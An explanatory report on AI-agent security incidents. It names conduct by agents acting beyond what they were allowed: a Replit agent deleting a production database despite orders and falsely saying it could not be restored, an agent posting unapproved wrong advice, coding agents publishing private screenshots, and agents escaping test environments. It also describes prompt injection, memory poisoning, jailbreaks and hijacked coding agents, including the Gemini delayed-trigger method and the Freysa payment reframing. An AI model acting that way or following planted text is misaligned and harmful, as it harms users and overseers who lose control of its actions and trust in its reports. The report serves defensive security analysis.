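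Reports of the Claude flaw differ in how serious they make it sound. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, writes that any extension the user installs could hijack Claude. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the extension must already be able to run a script on claude.ai. That narrows the risk, although many ordinary extensions ask for permission to run on every site. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) says Claude could act without the user's approval, but by default Claude shows a box the user must click before the task begins. The attack is silent only if the user has switched on "Act without asking". Manifold rates the flaw high severity with the default setting and critical without the approval box.

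### What the cases have in common

In each case, the victim trusted the assistant and had given it access to private data for good reasons. The assistant, or the software around it, then accepted something from outside as a legitimate request. In most cases the data left through an ordinary feature that nobody had treated as a way to send messages, such as loading a picture in an answer or Bing's image lookup. Microsoft had put the Teams service and Bing on its lists of safe destinations, but the lists only controlled which site the user's program contacted, not what an approved site did next.

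The two form attacks fit this pattern less well, because email is an obvious way to send data out. In those cases, the companies had overlooked that a stranger's form could trigger the email. The flaw reported in Claude for Chrome was also in how input reached the agent.

Researchers have often found a new attack after a company fixed an earlier one. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, a flaw that could have exposed Gmail data through ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Radware, which had found the flaw, used what it had learned to develop another attack, ZombieAgent, and reported it to OpenAI the same month. Varonis used a one-click link against Copilot Personal in an attack called Reprompt, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. SearchLeak later used the same technique on the business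 version of Copilot, which was supposed to have stronger protection.

In May 2026, after researchers reported a flaw called ClaudeBleed, Anthropic stopped other extensions from giving Claude for Chrome arbitrary instructions and limited them to a fixed set of tasks. This greatly reduced what an attacker could request, but some of the permitted tasks read private data, and the software still did not check who was requesting them.

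Capsule, which found the flaw in Copilot Studio, says Microsoft's patch did not fully stop data from leaking, according to the news site Claw Times. Microsoft's entry for the flaw lists an official fix. Both can be true if the fix blocked the reported route but left another open. Salesforce described a similarly narrow fix, saying it had "remediated the specific scenario described", in a reply that Claw Times quotes from VentureBeat. The company also made agents ask a person before acting by email, which protects against more than one wording of the attack if the person reads the request.

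Repairs took weeks to months. Microsoft patched Copilot Studio 52 days after Capsule reported the flaw, according to the dates in Claw Times. OpenAI took about three months to fix ZombieAgent; TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates the patch to 16 December 2025. CoSnitch stayed open for about eight months, from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic received Manifold's report on 21 May 2026 and acknowledged it the next day, but TechRadar reports that the flaw was still present in the version released on 7 July, eight updates later.

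All of these except Claude for Chrome are online services, which the maker can repair for everyone at once. But until the maker acts, customers can do little except disconnect their accounts or give the assistant access to less data.

### Did criminals use any of these flaws?

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its advisory on SearchLeak, lists the flaw as not exploited. Microsoft's advisory on CoSnitch does the same, and Varonis told TechRadar that it had found no sign of abuse. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's data, which list the same status for a flaw in Copilot Studio. These entries are short answers to a standard question and don't explain how Microsoft checked for exploitation. They are still better evidence than a news report, because Microsoft can see traffic that others cannot.

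Microsoft's records also help to establish which product a flaw affected. Its CoSnitch advisory lists only the web version of Copilot, and UNU confirms that the business version, 365 Copilot, was not affected. An entry in a public database of AI incidents, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, wrongly includes 365 Copilot. The business version has had other flaws, including SearchLeak and another that could disclose information, for which Microsoft published an advisory in May 2026.

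Aim, Radware, Capsule, Manifold and Varonis, which found these flaws, are all security companies with a commercial interest in making them sound alarming. Goldman notes that Aim was already offering protective measures to clients who used other agents. This interest is a reason to be cautious about claims that attacks are already under way, but not to doubt that the flaws existed, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce fixed them and Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report.

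In Radware's announcement of the ZombieAgent attack, one of its vice presidents says that companies cannot see what their agents do and that attackers "are already exploiting" this blind spot. The legal notice at the end gives that sentence as an example of a "forward-looking" statement, the category that American securities law uses for plans, opinions and predictions. The announcement names no victim. *ZombieAgent*, a blog post from another security vendor, PointGuard AI, repeatedly calls the case a "breach" but says that researchers identified the attack in controlled research.

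Later accounts have reported demonstrations as actual thefts. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says that data was stolen before OpenAI's patch, but Radware did not report any theft. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* says that the Copilot Studio and Agentforce flaws were "exploited in practice", which contradicts Microsoft's record for Copilot Studio. The OECD database labels the text of these entries as AI-generated. Its CoSnitch entry shows how the mistake can arise. The entry classifies the case as an incident because researchers had "actively demonstrated" the flaw, which it treats as evidence of harm or at least of a direct path to harm.

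*The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), an academic paper, makes the same mistake about EchoLeak, describing it as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration from a production environment". Reddy and Gujral may have contributed to the confusion by calling EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a live product. However, their own timeline records no evidence of attacks outside research.

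Automated forecasts can mislead in a similar way. The GCVE page on EchoLeak gives a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate was about 7%, although Microsoft had fixed the only copy of the service a year and a half earlier.

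## How can an agent be steered into harmful actions?

Making an agent take a harmful action requires less than using it to steal data, because the attacker doesn't need a way to get data out. To delete a file or open a window, the attacker only has to get an agent with the right tool to read their text. Blocking the routes by which data leaves, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, does not protect against such actions.

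The harm also happens as soon as the tool runs, whereas stolen data usually hurts no one until the thief uses it. How much the victim can undo depends on the action. The victim can switch a light back off but can recover a deleted file only from a backup, and nobody can recall a cryptocurrency payment made on a blockchain.

### Money: the Freysa contest

Freysa was an AI agent that guarded a cryptocurrency prize in a public game. From 22 November 2024, people could pay to send it messages, and whoever persuaded it to release the prize could keep the money. The first message cost $10 and each later one 0.78% more, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. The organisers added 70% of the fees to the prize, which reached $47,316.05. By then, 195 people had sent 482 messages and the price of a message had risen to $444.36, Willison (2024) reports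 in *0xfreysa/agent*.

One losing player argued that paying out would build trust between humans and AI. The winner, known as p0pular.eth, offered a $100 donation instead of asking for the prize. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* explains that this player had first convinced Freysa that its payment function also handled incoming money. When Freysa called the function to accept the donation, it sent the player the whole prize. The reframed web pages in Rahman and Kim's experiments similarly made a forbidden act look like a routine step.

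OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) classifies the case as an incident that harmed property and calls the transfer unauthorised. This is misleading, because the aim of the game was to get Freysa to transfer the money. The attack was a direct prompt injection, in which the attacker typed messages to the agent, and players could read Freysa's instructions and source code in advance. Willison describes the game as in effect a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive.

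However, the contest involved real money, and it shows why a low attack success rate may not protect an agent that can make payments. The first 481 messages failed, and the next one won the entire prize. Freysa's players had to pay for every attempt, but an attacker who emails a company's payment agent can try again for almost nothing.

### Physical devices: the calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that a stranger's calendar invitation could make Gemini, Google's assistant, operate devices in someone's home. In this demonstration, the researchers attacked only their own accounts, and the devices were in an apartment in Tel Aviv, according to BGR's *Hackers Used An Infected Calendar Invite To Hack Gemini*. The researchers believe this might be the first time that hacking a generative AI system had physical consequences.

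The attacker put instructions in the title of an invitation. When the user asked Gemini about the week's events, Gemini read that title along with the others. It waited until the user thanked it for the answer, then opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation.

The delay got the attack past one of Google's safeguards. Gemini has a central model, the orchestrator, and separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, so the calendar agent could not operate the windows itself. But it passed its output, including the planted text, to the orchestrator, which acted on that text when the user sent their next message. Brodt and colleagues note that waiting also gets around a defence in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads anything from outside. The user's next message starts a new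 plan, with the planted text already in the context.

Other invitations made Gemini delete a calendar event, or open Zoom on the user's phone and stream video to the attacker. The researchers count 14 scenarios in all. They took one, a false memory, from another researcher's work. They describe a self-spreading version only as something an attacker could build.

The attacker needed to know the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar had to accept the invitation. Users can set their calendars to refuse invitations from strangers, but the researchers expected most people to keep the default setting. They also noted that a former friend or a jealous spouse would count as a known sender even if the victim changed it.

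Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario on several scales of harm. An action that is easy to reverse can still lead to irreversible harm, so its ratings can differ between scales. Opening a window, for example, is minor on the scale that measures how easily the victim can reverse the action, because the user can close it, but severe on the safety scale, because a burglar might climb in first.

The researchers rated ten of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse. Those ratings depend on a "likelihood" score, which was "very likely" for almost every attack. The score measures how easy an attack is, based on the skill, equipment, knowledge and time an attacker would need, not how often anyone attempts one. Andy Wen, a security manager at Google Workspace, said in August 2025 that such attacks were extremely rare in the real world, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to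 take control of a smart home*. Google has an interest in saying so, but the researchers did not report any victims either.

Google received the report on 22 February 2025. It responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injections. Google described the techniques as "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live product. The researchers rescored the attacks against a set of defences they recommend, and estimate that these would reduce the risk to between very low and medium. They did not test Google's repairs.

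### Code and files: the Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an intruder added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers that runs as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code, and the code reached real users. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), Amazon's system for building the extension held an access token for GitHub, the site that stores the extension's source code, and the token had broader permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to add code to the public source, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

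The code ran when a programmer started the extension and was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. That agent can act on the programmer's computer. The security firm Nudge Security writes that the planted instructions threatened files and cloud resources and could have caused serious disruption if the agent had carried them out.

A syntax error in the intruder's code prevented the call. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the code therefore changed nothing in its services or in customers' systems. The extension is open source, so outsiders could look for the error themselves. Amazon replaced the token, withdrew the version and told everyone who had installed it to update.

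Amazon's first account was vaguer. Its bulletin of 23 July, preserved in TheNote's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), said that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification" and that end-users were not affected. The revision of 25 July acknowledged that the malicious code "was distributed with the extension". Both versions say the code did no harm, but only the second makes clear that a typing mistake prevented any damage.

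The intruder broke in by conventional means and relied on AI only to do the intended damage. The victims already had an agent that could find and delete files on request, so the intruder did not have to write a program to do it. Training the agent to distrust web pages and emails would probably not have helped, since the order would have come from Amazon's own extension. If the attack had worked, a victim's records might have shown only that their own agent had deleted their files. An investigator could easily have taken this for a mistake, because agents sometimes delete files with no attacker involved.

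Researchers have also shown that a coding agent can take instructions from the files it works on. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responded to blog posts that demonstrated this on Amazon Q. If the agent opened a malicious file during a chat, some commands could run without the programmer's approval. In June 2026, Amazon disclosed a flaw that attackers could exploit without misleading the model. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), opening a malicious project could automatically run commands from its configuration files once the user had marked the project as trusted.

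### False memories

An agent with long-term memory can carry an attacker's text from one session into another. Personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, keep notes about the user's preferences, contacts and past tasks. The software loads some of these notes into the context at the start of each task, and the agent can edit them as it works. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't need access to the notes, because the agent may save corrupted material from its tools during normal operation.

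An attacker might send an email claiming that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent records the new number, and three weeks later, when the user asks it to pay the supplier, it sends the money to the attacker. By then the email may no longer be in the agent's context. The software labelled the email as tool output when the agent first read it, but the agent now gets the false number from its own notes, which it has more reason to trust. An investigator who looked only at the day of the payment would find a genuine request and an agent that followed its records.

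In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether one email could plant a false memory in an agent. They trained a small language model to write the emails and tested them on 56 cases it had not seen in training. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, did not tell the user and acted on the memory in a later session.

The table gives the success rates for four combinations of agent and model. In the first column, the agent checked the inbox on a schedule with no user present. In the second, a user asked it to go through the mail. In the third, the user also asked it to report what it had checked and done.

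| Agent and model | Scheduled check | User asks about mail | User also asks for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

Asking for a report mostly made the attack visible rather than preventing it, although it looks like a near-complete fix for GPT-5.4. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases and acted on it in 48.2%. It had usually told the user, who would have needed to notice the entry and delete it. During a scheduled check, no user is present to ask for a report.

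Zhang and colleagues tried five kinds of hand-written attack for comparison, and all of them failed completely on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. As in Rahman and Kim's study, text that looked like ordinary material worked on models that resisted familiar tricks.

The experiments used invented users on isolated computers. Each began with the email already in the inbox, whereas a real attacker would also have to get past spam filters. Other language models judged whether the attacks had worked. The researchers checked that a false memory lasted into a later session, but not whether it would survive weeks of use, during which an agent may rewrite or drop its notes. Models also sometimes declined to act on false memories about cybersecurity.

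Research on these delays is recent. Chu, whose survey runs to April 2026, found no benchmark that tested attacks across sessions. Since then, *MemoryDojo* (2026) has tracked poisoned entries through many sessions while the agent kept adding memories. A single poisoned observation could affect later behaviour, but the effect varied widely between memory systems. Zhang's percentages may therefore not apply to other products.

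Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button asks the user's assistant to summarise the page, but also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. This count covers attempts, so it does not show how many assistants stored the instruction or changed their advice. A user who gets a biased recommendation months later would have little reason to connect it with the button.

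### Does prompt injection now work like malware?

Security teams often divide an intrusion into stages, called a kill chain, and try to stop it at any one of them. Brodt and colleagues apply this idea to prompt injection, calling the planted text "promptware". They argue that it has developed from a simple trick into malware with seven stages. They sort 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each one reached. The last column below comes from counting the entries in their list.

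| Stage | What happens in an attack on an agent | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model looks for data and tools it can use | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains available for later sessions | 17 |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new orders from the attacker | 2 |
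| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The agent does what the attacker wanted | 36 |

The comparison with malware holds best for memory. In an October 2024 demonstration, planted memories made ChatGPT repeatedly check a GitHub page for new instructions, which let the attacker keep changing its orders. An infected computer in a criminal network works in much the same way. The stages also help designers, who can assume that some planted text will get in and then work to limit what happens next. An injection can do less to an agent that has no long-term memory and cannot message other agents.

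Attacks through planted text also differ from ordinary malware in important ways. A malicious program usually does the same thing each time it runs, while a model may ignore the planted text, a difference Brodt and colleagues note themselves. Remote control through prompts alone is also rare, with two cases in the list. In several other cases, the attacker used the model only to get in, by having the agent run a program, and then kept control of the computer with ordinary malware.

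Some of the stage counts are generous. EchoLeak's four listed stages include privilege escalation, because Copilot automatically mixed a stranger's email with company files, and persistence, because the email stayed in the mailbox. But Copilot normally worked that way, and almost any attack by email or calendar invitation would count as persistent by that standard. Of the 36 cases, 22 reach four stages or more, and five of those, including EchoLeak, would drop to three if text waiting in a mailbox or shared document did not count as persistence.

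The paper also reports that attacks have grown steadily more complex, from two or three stages in 2023 to four or five in recent cases. Most of that growth came early, as a test worm for email assistants reached five stages in March 2024 and nothing on the list has reached six. The growth may reflect the work of researchers more than that of criminals, because the list consists almost entirely of demonstrations. Researchers have a reason to publish something more elaborate than the last result, and products gained memory and new tools over the same period. Nassi is an author of both this paper and the Gemini study, and his group's demonstrations make up three of the nine five-stage cases.

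There is much less real-world evidence than the paper's terms "incidents" and "campaigns" suggest. Its example of the first real financial loss is Freysa, which it calls a heist. A note in its references says that hidden text that misled ChatGPT's search tool led to a cryptocurrency theft, but gives no details. The paper does not list the Amazon Q case, in which an intruder tried to turn agents against their users. That attack began with a misused access token rather than a prompt injection.

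The paper also cites the theft of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency from aixbt, an AI trading bot, in March 2025. It refers to two news reports whose headlines give different causes. According to one, somebody scammed the agent into sending the money, and according to the other, a hacker gained "unauthorized 'dashboard access'". If the second is right, the thief had access to the bot's controls and may not have needed to deceive the model.

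## How do intruders use agents as tools?

An intruder who runs an agent can give it instructions directly, without prompt injection. The agent can attack any organisation with computers on the internet, including one that has never used AI. It follows the same steps as a human hacker, such as looking for flaws, trying stolen passwords and searching through files, but a model writes the commands.

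Defences against prompt injection do not help the victim here, because a company can remove the send tool from its own agent but not from the attacker's. The attacker's model may refuse, since AI companies generally train their models not to help with break-ins. The companies also close the accounts of users they catch doing this. But an attacker can try a jailbreak or a cover story, or use a model that anyone can download and modify.

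Malware can also run an agent that the victim installed for ordinary work. This resembles a hijacking because the attacker commands someone else's agent, but the agent receives the order as if the user had typed it, as in SearchLeak.

| Arrangement | How the order reaches the agent | Who may have records of what the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | In a web page, email or file that the agent reads | The victim and the company that provides the agent |
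| Victim's agent run by malware | As a request from the user | The victim and the AI company, under the victim's account |
| Intruder's own agent | As a request from the intruder | The intruder and, unless the model runs on the intruder's own computers, the AI company |

When an intruder uses their own agent, the victim sees only the effects, which may look like a person's work. The table also leaves out attacks that no person wanted. Zimmermann (2026), in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*, mentions two autonomous OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

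### Malware that used the victim's own agent

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a program that software developers use to assemble large projects from their parts. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The malware ran on real developers' computers.

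The attackers first broke into the project by conventional means. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) explains that they exploited a flaw in an automated GitHub process to steal the token for publishing new versions of Nx. Anyone who installed one of the attackers' versions also ran a script hidden inside it. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the script searched the computer for sensitive files and checked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it prompted the agent to list sensitive files. The security firm Snyk reports that the script then copied the stolen data to a public GitHub page, where outsiders could read it too.

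The intruder in the Amazon Q case had tried something similar a month earlier and failed. Okta describes the Nx attack as a development of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs that are already on the computer. A coding agent suits this because it already has permission to read the developer's files and reads many of them in a normal day. Security software that would stop an unknown program from reading those files might allow the agent to do so.

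It is less clear how much the agents added. The script could search for files by itself, and developers often keep keys and tokens in standard places that a simple program can check. Kurmi (2025), of the security firm StepSecurity, reports that the malware took cryptocurrency wallets, tokens for GitHub and npm, and keys for logging in to other computers. A developer with none of the three agents would probably have lost much of this anyway. An agent might have found secrets in files with unusual names, but showing that would require comparing what the malware took from computers with and without an agent. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) says only that the malware "attempted" to use the agents. Kurmi calls the attack the first documented case of its kind, but that does not necessarily mean it was more effective.

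The number of victims is also uncertain. Kurmi writes that the malicious versions were available for just over five hours and may have exposed thousands of developers. Okta refers to thousands of stolen credentials, but one developer can have several. The weekly download figure overstates the size of the attack. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 140,000 would fall within five hours, and many of those would be automatic or for older versions.

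AI may also have played a part earlier. Snyk estimates that Claude Code wrote code contributed to the project on 21 August, three days before a malicious change made the publishing process send its token to the attackers. Even if this is right, it doesn't show who was using the tool or whether they meant any harm.

### The extortion campaign of July 2025

In the same month as the Nx attack, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and leaves an AI to write it. Anthropic counted at least 17 victim organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

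This attacker threatened to publish the stolen data, which included medical and financial records, rather than encrypt the victims' files and sell them the key, as ransomware gangs usually do. The Japan Times (2025) reports demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, while The Hacker News (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that some exceeded $500,000.

Besides writing code, Claude analyzed the stolen financial data to work out how much to demand from each victim and wrote the ransom notes that appeared on victims' screens, according to a passage from Anthropic in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", OODA Loop reports.

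The human did more than watch, although that phrase could suggest otherwise. The attacker had written operational instructions that Claude Code received in every session, and Anthropic attributes the targeting and the threats to the attacker. An agent can carry out every stage of an operation while a person decides what it is for and how it should proceed. How often the attacker corrected Claude, or took over when it got stuck, matters more in assessing AI's role than the number of stages Claude worked on.

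Klein also said that a single person could now do what might once have taken a team. If so, the agent mainly supplied labour. An extortionist normally has to read a large amount of stolen material to find what would hurt each victim most, and a model can do that quickly for many victims at once. The attacks on seventeen organisations in about a month are consistent with this, but Klein's comparison with a team is an experienced investigator's judgement rather than a measurement. The comparison would be easier to assess with figures for how many organisations similar criminals attack without AI.

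Anthropic is well placed to describe what Claude did, because the attacker was using its service, but it knows less about what the attacker did outside Claude. It also has a commercial interest in presenting its models as capable and itself as vigilant, although admitting that a criminal used its product against emergency services is bad publicity. In November 2025 the company reported another campaign, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations.

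### CodeWall's agent and McKinsey

Security firms that attack companies with their own agents publish their methods, which criminals seldom do, so their accounts give more detail about how the agents got in. In late February 2026, the start-up CodeWall used an agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. More than 43,000 employees can use Lilli to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. The attack was a demonstration on a live system, and DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) notes that it was invited under a vulnerability programme.

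CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says the agent started with only a domain name, without credentials or inside knowledge. No human guided it after CodeWall picked the target. Within two hours it could read and change everything in Lilli's main database.

The flaws that let the agent in had little to do with AI. The Stack reports that 22 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli accepted requests from other software, did not require a login. One of them was open to SQL injection, an attack that developers have long known how to prevent.

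AI mattered more for what an attacker could have done next. The database that CodeWall reached through an ordinary break-in also held Lilli's system prompts, which tell the model how to behave. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that an attacker could have rewritten them and changed how Lilli worked for all its users without anyone noticing. Better training against prompt injection would not have protected the consultants who trusted Lilli, because the model gives system instructions the highest priority.

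DHInsights lists 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files among the data involved. CodeWall calls the data "accessible", so the agent may not have copied or read all of it. The Stack describes the 728,000 items as private files, but OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) describes them as file names, which would usually reveal much less. OECD also says that no client data was compromised, but this is another of its AI-generated summaries.

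*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, describes the flaw as credible but the claimed scope as "not fully evidenced". This seems right. According to The Decoder, McKinsey patched the system within a day, which is good evidence that the flaw existed but not of how much the agent accessed.

Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the attack took two hours and $20 in model fees. At that price, an attacker could afford to try thousands of companies. But the $20 excludes the cost of building the agent, and one success does not show how often the agent would fail against other targets. It is also unclear how much faster the agent was than the alternatives. Programs that search for SQL injection flaws have existed for many years, so a fair test would time the agent, one of those programs and a human tester on the same system.

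### Cathedral's agents and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, announced that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Its four founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral carried out the test under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. The test was therefore a demonstration, although Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules.

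The agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for administration, sales, human resources and IT. They did not attack Claude. Most of what the public knows comes from a draft of Cathedral's report, which the Washington Post saw, and from Anthropic's reply. The two companies disagree on several points.

| Point | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
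| Time | Less than 12 hours to find paths to sensitive data | Several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
| Data | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records, but no Claude conversations, source code or model weights |
| Conduct | Researchers kept their access to data to a minimum | Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing |
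| Importance | A warning to every company in America | Cathedral overstated the implications for national security |

The accounts of the data are compatible. Salaries and job offers could have come from the HR systems that Anthropic says the agents reached, and its list of what they did not reach does not mention transcripts or Slack messages. Losing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have been far more serious, because a thief could use them to run the model. But internal messages about unreleased models could also be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, so the intrusion may still have been serious even without the loss of weights.

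The disagreement about time affects what the agents appear to have achieved. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* concludes that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase. If Anthropic is right about the earlier attempts, the whole effort took days, and Anthropic's own software withstood the same attackers. In that case, the decisive step was to switch from Anthropic's software to its suppliers' products. If Cathedral's staff made that choice, the agents searched quickly where people had directed them, but if the agents made it themselves, they did something closer to planning an intrusion.

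Anthropic also told the Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The word "some" implies that other activity went unflagged, and a real intruder would not have reported it. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes the company as saying it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

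Cathedral and Anthropic each have reasons to describe the incident in their own favor. Cathedral sells AI-driven security to the military and was valued at $1.4 billion, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). One founder, Gavin Kliger, had been chief data officer at the Pentagon and was reportedly involved in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. Outsiders can check little of either account, because neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws.

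The weakness existed before the agents did. Connecting outside applications to company systems was already a huge problem for everyone, said Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). An agent still needs a flaw to exploit, but Cathedral's test suggests that a company may have less time to fix one before somebody finds it. Showing how much less would require comparing the reported 12 hours with the time a human would take.

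### Do agents help less skilled intruders?

These cases are weak evidence that agents let beginners carry out serious attacks. CodeWall's founder is a former cybersecurity consultant, Cathedral is a security company, and the Nx attackers could steal a publishing token before they used anyone's agent. Klein's remark about replacing a team was explicitly about "sophisticated" criminals. A separate case study in Anthropic's August report, headed "no-code malware", is more relevant because it describes the sale of AI-generated ransomware. Someone who sells software they could not have written has gained a skill, at least while they can use the model.

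There is better evidence that agents let one person attack many targets. Yildirim cites a Reuters report about a Chinese-speaking hacker who used agents running on Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over several weeks in 2026, the hacker targeted more than 1,200 websites and broke into more than 100 of them. Unlike the other cases, this one includes a count of failures. About eleven in twelve attempts failed, which would waste much of a person's time if they worked by hand but matters little if each attempt takes little effort. Hackers also ran automated attacks on thousands of sites before they had agents, so the figures do not show how much the models added. It is unclear how much data, if any, the hacker stole.

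## How do agents leak data or cause damage with no attacker?

Agents can also leak or destroy data without an attacker. Many of the known cases start when an agent hits an obstacle during an ordinary task, such as a missing file or a website feature that works only for humans. The agent looks for another way to finish and finds one because it has more access than the task needs. A careful employee might find the same workaround, but would probably ask somebody before deleting a database or publishing a customer's bill.

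### Databases and internal data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's production database, which held real records, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his approval. It could do so because it had direct access to that database and no software enforced Lemkin's order, which was only text in the agent's context. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from production ones.

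daily.dev, a news service for programmers, describes another agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. It used an access token that had nothing to do with its task and carried more permissions than it should have. The service advises developers to give each token only the permissions its job requires, and not to rely on instructions in a prompt for security.

At Meta, an agent contributed to a leak without accessing the data. The Information, a news site, reported in March 2026 that an engineer had asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on a company forum without asking the engineer first, and the answer was wrong. The colleague followed it, and for about two hours employees could see company and user data they had no permission to see. The agent needed only permission to post, and nobody checked its advice before the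 colleague acted on it. Because a person made the change that exposed the data, the agent's log might have recorded no action more serious than a forum post.

### Screenshots and passwords

In September 2026, the security firm Glow disclosed a leak it called PixelLeak. Developers had asked coding agents to change how a program looked and to attach before-and-after screenshots for reviewers. GitHub lets people add images to a review in a web browser, but the agents worked through text commands, which could not do this. Many agents therefore put the screenshots on a public page, where anyone could see them. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations.

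The agents could do this because they had permission to create public pages, usually in the developer's personal GitHub account, and did not have to ask before publishing. At one manufacturer, an agent published a utility company's billing records this way. The manufacturer's security team missed the page because it was outside the company's GitHub account, as were the pages in 93% of the cases. Programs that scan for leaked secrets did not help because they read text, not pictures.

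Glow reproduced the leak in a demonstration with Claude Code. The agent noted that reviewers could not see images stored in the private project and concluded that it had to host them elsewhere. In the reasoning Glow quotes, it did not mention that strangers would see them too. At one software company, over a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week and then published more than a thousand images and recordings.

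Agents may not be responsible for all the screenshots that Markovic (2026) attributes to them in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*. According to Glow, developers at about a third of the organisations were running gitshot, a small program that publishes screenshots for reviews. In several large organisations the agent had found gitshot itself, but elsewhere a person may have chosen it. The total also counts every image that anyone could have downloaded, whether or not anyone did.

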